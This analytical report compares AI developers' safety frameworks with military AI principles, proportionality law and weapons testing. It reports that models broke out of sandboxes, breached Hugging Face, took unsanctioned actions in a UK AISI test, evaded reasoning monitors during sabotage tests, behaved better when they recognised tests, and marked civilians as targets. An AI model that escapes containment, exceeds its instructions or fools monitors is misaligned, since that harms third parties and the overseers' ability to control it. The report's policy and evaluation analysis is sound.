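These positions conflict less than they appear to. A benchmark for objectivity tests a model's answers to questions, while the farmers are victims of an ordinary error that any commander would want to fix. The Pentagon could keep testing for such errors without contradicting the memorandum. But officials ordered to align all guidance with the memorandum may drop all work on bias because the American principle is called "equitable".

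The Seoul commitments give a ministry little help with bias. They concern severe risks, and a moderate difference in error rates between groups would rarely reach a threshold set for mass casualties. A signatory can keep all eight commitments without measuring bias. The ministry therefore has to test for bias itself or require the tests in the contract. It should test the finished system, because a model that is fair on civilian photographs may not be fair on drone footage.

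### The security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often train away its safeguards. The companies promised in Seoul to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and commitment III includes "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". That wording excludes weights the developer has published, but would normally cover those of a version retrained for a defence ministry.

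No defence list mentions model weights. The American and British principles require in general terms that systems be secure. NATO is more specific. Its members must try to protect their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", and should develop security certification with tailored audits to stress-test systems. Singapore wants designers to plan for cyberattacks and attempts to fool the AI. The match is partial because the companies worry mainly about theft and the defence bodies mainly about tampering, and an enemy can copy a model without interfering with its operation. NATO's 2024 revision came closer to covering theft, since it aims to reduce the risk that adversaries will exploit allied technology.

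The gap in the principles may not matter much in practice, since armed forces have long had separate, strict rules for protecting secrets. A classified network could well be a safer place for weights than a company's own servers. But the Pentagon now wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, at every level of classification, and its leaders have orders to remove obstacles to "Authorizations to Operate", the approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network. If suppliers have to install their weights on many networks under that schedule, thieves will have more places to steal them from, and security staff will have less time to check each network. The company's promise to invest in security does not clearly extend to copies that the ministry holds.

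### Differences among allies

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a comparison of allied countries for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that only the US had formally adopted principles. France and Australia had published the most detailed views, Britain and Canada were developing theirs, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely started. Even so, the allies seemed to be converging. They broadly agreed on complying with existing law, keeping humans central, finding ethical risks at the design stage, and taking technical steps to reduce those risks throughout a system's life. The differences were fewer and mostly concerned which civilian ideas about trust and accountability each ally brought into defence.

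Stanley-Lockman warned that significant differences over ethics could undermine a coalition. An ally with stricter standards might keep some of its systems out of a joint operation, and its partners might feel they were taking more than their share of the risk to life. Allies might also refuse to operate alongside a system they considered badly governed. She assumed that the Pentagon would lead on responsible AI, but the US turn of 2026 contradicts that assumption.

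Australia approached the problem from the practical end. As of November 2021 it had adopted no AI framework specifically for defence, according to Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*. Its defence scientists had instead published a method, built around questions about responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It has three tools:

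- a checklist, in which developers describe the military context, the decisions that the AI supports and the countermeasures against misuse
- a risk matrix, which lists each ethical risk with the actions to take, a timeline and the people responsible
- a legal and ethical plan, which contractors provide when a project's risk is above a certain threshold.

This technical report is in some respects closer to the Seoul commitments than any of the three official lists. It covers misuse, assigns people to particular risks, and sets a threshold, although crossing the threshold requires a document rather than a refusal to build. The report did not have the force of policy.

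Japan's defence ministry published five principles in November 2026, under which "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", as The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reported. Japan also wants systems that work with those of its allies, and wants to avoid depending on a single supplier.

These differences matter more in joint projects, such as the AI work under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the UK and the US. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic point to the partners' differing legal requirements and assurance standards, and the problem of dividing responsibility across borders. Three countries that all endorse "responsible" AI can still disagree about whose test results to accept and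 who is accountable for a failure.

### Whether the principles are too general

Some philosophers think such principles are too general to guide anyone. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue that the principles are like those in a constitution. People can interpret them by different methods and reach different results, and the principles cannot settle which result is right. Suppose a navy must choose between two systems for spotting mines. One finds more mines but nobody can explain its decisions, and the other is easier to understand but misses more. Reliability favours the first and traceability the second, so two officers could choose differently and both cite the same list of principles.

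Other critics go further. Blanchard and colleagues quote one who calls AI ethics principles "meaningless" and "toothless", and they cite a 2018 study that surveyed software engineering students and professional developers. It found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had read a code of ethics and those who had not. This is fairly good evidence against relying on a list of principles alone, but weaker evidence against principles that an organisation enforces through reviews and approvals, which the study did not test.

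Agreement between states makes the problem worse, because vague wording is easier to sign. The Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) calls the principles in one international text on military AI the "lowest common denominator", citing the text's statement that AI should be "ethical and human centric". Even so, roughly 30 of the governments present did not endorse the text.

Blanchard and colleagues think a ministry can narrow the possible readings of its principles by choosing a method openly, and they do not conclude that it should abandon them. They identify five choices it must make: how to divide up a system's lifecycle, whom to consult, what accountability is for, what to audit, and how to make systems transparent and traceable. Each choice affects the outcome. For example, a ministry that audits only what it can count will probably get superficial compliance.

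They also criticize existing methods. The Pentagon's 2022 implementation plan gives no guidance on what to do when two principles conflict, so the decision falls to practitioners who may have no training in ethics. A companion guide from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit lists questions such as "have you clearly defined tasks?" without criteria for a good answer. They also think the Australian method doesn't show how to turn its five topics into specific requirements.

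Britain offers a better example of an effective procedure. "Human-centricity" could mean almost anything, but a 2024 directive that Liivoja quotes requires staff to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group. They must also show that the good effects outweigh any bad ones. Officers can still disagree about how to weigh the effects, but they have to weigh them to comply with the principle.

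The Seoul commitments have the opposite weakness. They are almost entirely procedural, and once a company has written down its threshold, outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. But each company sets its own threshold, so two signatories could follow the same steps and one could release a much more dangerous model than the other.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) proposes adding procedures of this kind to defence, including named accountability roles, audits against benchmarks that developers have not seen, tiered deployment thresholds, and a NATO evaluation standard. Chateigner then asks what these safeguards would have changed in eight documented cases between 1988 and 2025, and finds that each safeguard addresses a kind of failure that happened, but none is enough alone. This is better evidence that the procedures are relevant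 than that they would have worked, because the right safeguard is easier to find when the outcome is already known.

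## Severe-risk thresholds and the law of armed conflict

A company sets its severe-risk threshold before it knows whether a model will reach it. When armed forces attack, the rule of proportionality applies, and the amount of civilian harm that the law tolerates depends on what the attack would achieve. Both rules compare a harm with something else, but neither is a version of the other, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

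### How a threshold works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, and capability thresholds are among the elements the frameworks share. The wording varies, but the reasoning usually has five steps:

1. The company names a severe harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) this means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
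2. It sets a capability level at which a model would meaningfully increase the risk of that harm. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is a model that helps someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat.
3. It tests whether the model has reached that level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model gets there.
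4. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and protecting its weights from thieves.
5. It estimates the residual risk and goes ahead only if that risk is low enough.

In symbols, the last step is:

proceed only if R < T

Here R is the residual risk and T is the most risk the company will accept. T differs from the capability level in step 2 because a model can be far above that level and still pass if its safeguards are good enough. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

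That assessment is difficult because the companies express T in words. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google wants it kept to an "acceptable level". OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths describes how severe a harm must be, not how likely it may be. A numerical T would have to combine severity and likelihood, for example as a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people.

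Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed threshold. It used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise and presents the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

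Google can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards. All this is hard to reconcile with commitment IV, which has no exception for competition, although the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### Proportionality has no fixed limit

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two, so whether the harm is excessive cannot be calculated, but a greater military advantage can justify greater civilian harm.

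A fixed limit T on expected civilian deaths cannot replace proportionality, because proportionality also depends on the military advantage expected from each attack. Suppose one attack would destroy an almost useless guard hut and probably kill two civilians, while another would destroy the headquarters directing an offensive and probably kill five. A commander could reasonably judge that only the attack on the headquarters is proportionate. But a limit that allowed five deaths would permit both attacks, and a limit low enough to forbid the attack on the hut would also forbid the attack on the headquarters.

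A company can't derive a severe-risk threshold from the proportionality rule. A decision to release a model involves no attack, target or commander. If a terrorist uses the model to make a nerve agent, there is no lawful military advantage to weigh against the deaths. If the company set the advantage at zero, any expected harm would be excessive and it could never release anything.

The two rules also add up harm differently. A severe-risk threshold covers the combined harm from what all of a model's users might do with it and what the model might do by itself, while the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. A thousand proportionate strikes, each expected to kill three civilians, would together be expected to kill 3,000, which is on the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm.

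Anthropic's new comparison of risks and benefits is closer to the legal rule of proportionality than a fixed threshold is, because greater benefits can justify greater risk. But Anthropic considers benefits to the world, whereas a commander considers the advantage to one side in a war. Google also calls "proportionality" central to its decisions, but uses the word to mean that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, which is unrelated to the legal rule.

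Some errors that matter a great deal when assessing proportionality have little bearing on severe-risk thresholds. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe an Israeli algorithm that used data from nearby cell towers to predict how many civilians an attack might affect. According to a Washington Post report they cite, it didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. This kind of error makes the expected civilian harm look too small, so a commander could approve a strike that a correct count would have ruled out. But because miscounting phones isn't a dangerous capability, a general-purpose model that made the same error could stay below every threshold in its developer's framework.

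### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule to its GPT-6 Astra model. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

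By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer, using flaws it had discovered itself. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company mostly slowed development rather than halting it. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. Axios'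 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework.

OpenAI then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and released Astra on 3 September. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to people doing defensive work.

Suppose a military cyber command wants to use the same model to switch off an enemy's air-defence network before a raid. The model would need to find a flaw that nobody else knows about, write the exploit and run the operation without a specialist guiding each step. These capabilities come very close to OpenAI's definition of the Critical level. The framework gives "hacking military or industrial systems" as an example of how such a model could lead to catastrophe, but hacking military systems is the command's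 job. If the command's version refused to help, that would be a defect, even though the same refusal in the public version would show that a safeguard was working.

The command's lawyers would instead need to establish that the network is a military objective and consider whether the attack might also cut off power to a hospital on the same grid. If the expected civilian harm isn't excessive and the planners have taken feasible precautions, the model's abilities are no reason to forbid the attack. A much weaker model that falls below every threshold could still help someone carry out an unlawful attack.

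R < T limits risk rather than banning an ability, so the conflict is less absolute than it looks. OpenAI already plans to give defenders more access than the public, and Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the filters that block dangerous requests. A company could treat the command as another trusted user and supply a less restricted model on a closed network. It would have to estimate R again for that version, which would lack some of the safeguards that justified the public release. If R came out above T, commitment IV would require the company to withhold the model, even if all the command's planned operations were lawful. Whether the government could override that decision depends largely on the supply contract.

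### Risks that change sign

R combines several risks, and a lawful military user turns only some of them into benefits.

| Risk | With a public release | With a lawful military user | Does it change sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Criminals or hostile states attack critical systems | The force gains a means of lawful attack | Yes, for lawful operations |
| Knowledge of other weapons | A hostile group learns to build them | The force improves weapons it may lawfully have | Sometimes |
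| Theft of the model | A thief runs it without the developer's monitoring | The thief may get a version with fewer refusals | No |
| Unintended behaviour | The model exceeds its instructions | It does so with access to military systems | No |
| Biological weapons | A novice or a skilled group makes a pathogen | A treaty bans the weapon whatever its military value | No |

The row on other weapons is the least clear-cut. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks but tracks them less closely than biological ones. It would decide on safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. A model's help could be useful to a government laboratory that already designs warheads but would be alarming in almost anyone else's hands.

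Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. A defence ministry that pays for faster weapons research may want to upset that balance in its own favour. In that case, the ministry sees the change as a benefit, but it remains a risk for the rest of the world. The same is true of cyber offence. A company that accepts the ministry's view is in effect taking sides, which a threshold based only on capability did not require.

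Unintended behaviour is bad for every user. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at hiding what it is doing. When testers told it to sabotage a task undetected, it could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. If the cyber command's model strayed from the air-defence network into a neutral country's systems, the command could face a diplomatic crisis as well as a failed operation.

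The risk of theft may be worse for military models. A model with its cyber refusals removed is a more attractive target, and the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services. A closed network helps, but it has to withstand much more determined attackers than most companies plan for.

The law on biological weapons is closer to a fixed limit than to a proportionality test, because no military advantage makes these weapons lawful. Defensive research is allowed, so a military laboratory working on vaccines might have good reason to ask questions that a model's public version refuses to answer. That supports careful exemptions, but help with a weapon still doesn't count as a benefit. Companies also haven't always assumed that governments are safe users. Anthropic's published version history (2026) records a threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help "moderately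 resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Whether thresholds weaken safety engineering

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, object to how companies set T. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and Manhattan Project veteran who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

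The Pentagon's ethical principles contain no threshold for intolerable risk, but its engineering standards contain something like one for accidents (R < T, where risk R must stay below threshold T). The US military standard MIL-STD-882 defines thresholds for acceptable risk and calls for engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies both measure the risk and decide how much of it everyone else must accept. The companies also borrow established terms and change their meaning. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. An earlier analysis of how much risk is tolerable sets the limit that the safety case has to meet. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for using safety cases to set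 the limits. Google's 2026 framework is somewhat better on this point, since the safety case now informs the assessment of residual risk, but the framework still describes the limit only as an "acceptable level".

They contrast this vagueness with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for how reliably a safety function must work. At the lowest level it may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. That 8.5% failure rate would put refusals, taken alone, at the lowest level. The comparison gives some idea of how far apart the two traditions are, but it is rough, because OpenAI has other layers of protection and because attackers can raise the failure rate by finding prompts that work, which doesn't happen with a part such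 as a valve.

The danger for defence is that an official sees familiar words such as "safety case" and approves a system that nobody has properly assessed for its military use. Khlaaf and West think talk of an arms race with China makes this more likely by turning rapid adoption into a goal in itself, and they predict a race to the bottom. Anthropic's 2026 revision is fairly good evidence for part of that prediction, since the company gave competition as its reason for dropping an absolute commitment. There is less evidence that company frameworks are displacing military standards. Khlaaf and West point to a Pentagon task force that evaluated models by their general capabilities, but they don't identify a military standard that a ministry abandoned because of a company's framework.

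The best reply is that thresholds address harms the older methods were never meant to cover. Safety engineers mostly study what happens when a system malfunctions while doing a defined job. A model that correctly explains how to make a pathogen hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, so an analysis of its possible faults could miss the danger completely, and making the model more reliable would only improve its instructions. Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools.

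Khlaaf and West anticipate some of this. They say misuse is not new, citing nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. Those examples show that engineers have long known about misuse, but not that anyone could use a reactor's safety case to determine whether a chatbot can help a terrorist. They also dismissed claims about models acting autonomously as speculative, a position that was easier to take in April 2025 than after the Hugging Face breach. They accept that capability tests can be useful when combined with systematic safety analysis.

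The reply justifies using thresholds in addition to safety engineering, but not in place of it. Anthropic and Google don't claim otherwise. Anthropic says its policy is not "designed to be comprehensive", and Google says other considerations may call for stricter measures than its framework does. A ministry would still need its own engineering limits to catch errors like the miscounted phones, which a company's thresholds would miss.

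## Testing a model and testing a military system

When a company tests a frontier model before release, it mostly looks for capabilities the model should not have and for things it can do but should not. A military tester checks whether a system can do a particular job, such as spotting mines or steering a drone, when ordinary troops operate it in bad weather while an enemy tries to stop them. Both call their work evaluation. A ministry that buys a frontier model will probably receive a long document of the company's results, and it would be easy to mistake them for evidence that the model can do a military job under those conditions.

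### What each side looks for

Civilian evaluators test a model's abilities and behaviour. To find the most it can do at a task such as hacking, they often give it tools and switch off its safeguards. They also check whether it deceives people, hides its work or goes beyond its instructions.

In a 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario for a follow-up report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real,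 unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the testers asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that it would be harmful, so testers who only asked it questions would have missed the problem.

Military testing usually has two stages. Engineers first check a system against its specifications. Operational testers then have typical users operate it in conditions as close to war as they can manage, while others play the enemy and might jam a drone's radio link or park decoy tanks in a field. The American and NATO reliability principles fit this arrangement because they require a system to have a defined use and to be tested within it.

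### Why a pass does not carry over

Testing a system on a defined job can produce a failure rate. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a rate of 0.01%, the limit at the strictest Safety Integrity Level, they would need about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble real use. If an enemy finds a decoy that fools the system, they will build many more, and the measured failure rate will no longer apply.

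No similar formula exists for dangerous abilities, because testers are looking for the worst case and cannot draw a representative sample of worst cases. One success proves that a model has an ability, but 300 failures may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or gave the model the wrong tools.

Suppose an army wants a model to turn intercepted radio messages into a map of enemy positions. The developer has good evidence that the model won't help a novice make a pathogen, but the army can't infer from this how often the model will misplace a battalion when half of the messages are fakes. So the army runs its own trials and finds an acceptable error rate. But those trials don't show whether the model, if it had a network connection and too few messages, would break into somebody else's system to get more, because the test plan covers only the job the model was given.

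The two kinds of test overlap most on security. Both the company and the army would count it as a failure if the model followed hidden instructions in a document that an enemy had planted.

### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

In the US, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, describes it as the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work as intended before they reach the field. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by statute.

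The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed to the fall. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some now oversee programmes in areas of warfare they don't know well.

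The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). At the time, a Senate committee was drafting a bill that would make the same office responsible for checking autonomous weapons and military AI against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office also removed all its public reports from its website in August. Two Democratic lawmakers demanded an explanation.

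For AI, the worst gap is probably in the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which use a streamlined route for fielding new equipment. DOT&E got $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but Scanlon reports that by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active ones. A general-purpose model that staff use through a chat window may not count as a weapon programme. Given the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, a year-long operational test would end after the department had already replaced the tested model several times.

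GAO has separately recommended changes to make the department's test policies suit AI better. It wants testers involved when officials first plan a purchase, repeated testing instead of one large trial, continuing input from users, and more use of digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system). The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

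### JSP 936 and AI readiness levels

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is an internal rulebook for the armed forces and the ministry's civil servants. This one turns the five British principles into duties for the teams that develop, buy and use AI, and it covers quality, safety and security throughout a system's life. The rule about identifying everyone a system affects comes from JSP 936. Unlike DOT&E, which is a testing office, JSP 936 is a set of requirements, so its effect depends heavily on how thoroughly each team gathers its evidence and who checks it.

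Defence departments also grade new technology by its maturity. The usual scale has nine technology readiness levels, from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked successfully in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale suits hardware much better than AI. A prototype can work in an operational setting, which is level 7, and still fail when it encounters something missing from its training data. The scale also omits data quality and whether operators trust the system too much or too little.

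Browne and Bailey would keep the stages and add five criteria, each of which a system must pass before deployment:

- alignment: its behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence: test evidence, including evidence from stress tests, supports the trust that people place in it
- governance: somebody audits it, monitors it and can shut it down
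- data readiness: the training and test data are good enough for the mission
- human readiness: operators have the training and procedures to use it properly.

The alignment criterion is the closest to civilian testing. Testers would put a system through many scenarios, and it would pass if "extensive testing" found no forbidden behavior. Browne and Bailey don't say how many trials count as extensive, though by the arithmetic above, 300 and 30,000 are very different tests. They do accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible and that a single system may need thousands of simulated sorties.

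The framework covers narrow systems that perform specific tasks under human supervision, including language software for analysing intelligence. It could therefore cover one defined use of a frontier model. It wouldn't give the model itself a readiness level, because a model that is ready to summarise maintenance logs may be far from ready to suggest targets.

### Commercial models asked to find targets

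In November 2026 Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, ran a test that fell between these two kinds. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether commercial models would refuse to identify military targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the sample was 14 models from eight developers. Two of the three exercises used mostly synthetic drone images of an imagined battlefield in Ukraine, and the third used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

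Refusals were uncommon, and the testers could nearly always get round them. No developer's automatic filter blocked a request. In the drone exercises, the models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Most continued after the testers showed them images of casualties. Many marked the school in Minab, where an American strike in February 2026 had killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied immediately. That sounds less alarming than saying refusals were uncommon, but both can be true, because a model that refuses once may comply with most other requests.

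The study is good evidence that the developers' safeguards don't cover this use. Vals AI says that most safety testing concerns cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, with comparatively little work on conventional weapons. The Seoul commitments would produce roughly this pattern, because they let each company decide which risks count as severe.

Vals AI's testing is much weaker evidence about how a military system would perform. It did not specifically measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it didn't test the models in real American military workflows. The models also typically refused to make the decision to strike, so the testers asked only for information that would inform that decision.

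As with cyberattacks, a refusal that reassures the company may look like a defect to a ministry with a lawful target. The ministry would worry about the marked ambulances instead. A perfectly accurate model that helped anyone who asked would satisfy the ministry but fail the company's test, while one that refused everything would do the reverse.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early war-game study published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers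 framed the scenario made a large difference.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a longer game. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words so that no numbers revealed the order. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

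| Highest level reached, share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or beyond | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars in the bottom row, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini chose nuclear war deliberately. The second row may overstate the actual use of weapons, because it also seems to count models that jumped straight to threatening strategic strikes. The percentages fit only 14 appearances per model, so one game moves a figure by about seven points.

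In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a time limit, it reached that level every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so something other than the time limit could explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

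### What simulations can say about a command staff

A simulation can show that a model has a tendency, and it lets testers compare models under the same conditions. This makes the deadline result useful to a military tester. If the words "you have until noon" can change a model's advice, the tester should run every scenario with and without them.

The simulations can't show how likely a real staff is to escalate. Payne's models had sole authority over a country, whereas a model in a headquarters would normally be a decision-support system, and officers, lawyers and probably allies would review its advice before anybody acted on it. They might reject a reckless suggestion immediately, or they might accept it because they were tired and the model's earlier suggestions had been good. Browne and Bailey note that people have both trusted military automation blindly and ignored it when it was right,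 so human involvement could make escalation more or less likely.

The games also had no real stakes, and every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. Payne had no human players to compare the models with. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, but a ministry needs to know how people behave when they work with models. The obvious experiment would give the same crisis to several real staffs, some with the model and some without, and count how often each group escalated. It would be slow and expensive because each staff produces only one result per exercise.

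All three models in Payne's games are also several versions behind the latest. Newer versions may be more or less aggressive, and the 2026 figures don't show which.

### Weaknesses in the civilian tests

Civilian evaluators have at least as much trouble showing that a model is safe as military testers have showing that a system works. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of serious misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from causing a catastrophe. It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as the models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

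METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This should worry a ministry that wants the most capable model it can get, because reassurance that depends on a model's limits disappears as models improve.

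The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

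Models that can detect tests pose a new problem for weapons testers, because a missile doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute reran its hacking scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. An army that received the improved result would have no way to tell whether the models were better behaved or only better at detecting tests.

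### What a joint test would have to add

The civilian test would first have to use the ministry's version of the model, connected to the same tools and databases it will have in service. The evaluators would also have to judge refusals differently. Counting them makes sense for a model the public uses, but for a lawful military user the evaluators should check whether the model separates lawful requests from unlawful ones, for instance by marking an armoured vehicle as a target and declining to mark the ambulance beside it. Finally, they would have to report error rates for the ministry's task, which most safety evaluations leave out.

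The military test would need to set aside time for some testers to depart from the plan and find out what the system can do beyond its task, what a disloyal operator could get from it, and whether it exceeds its instructions when the job becomes difficult. Testers would repeat each scenario many times with different wording and deadlines, because the software can answer the same question differently on another occasion, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how it will behave. They would also compare how staff perform with the model and how the same staff perform alone.

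Armed forces can also help with testing because they already run closed ranges where dangerous activity can take place without reaching the public. Such a range would have contained the British hacking test. Large exercises also produce thousands of genuine messages between real people, which may be harder for a model to distinguish from a real war than an evaluator's invented scenario would be.

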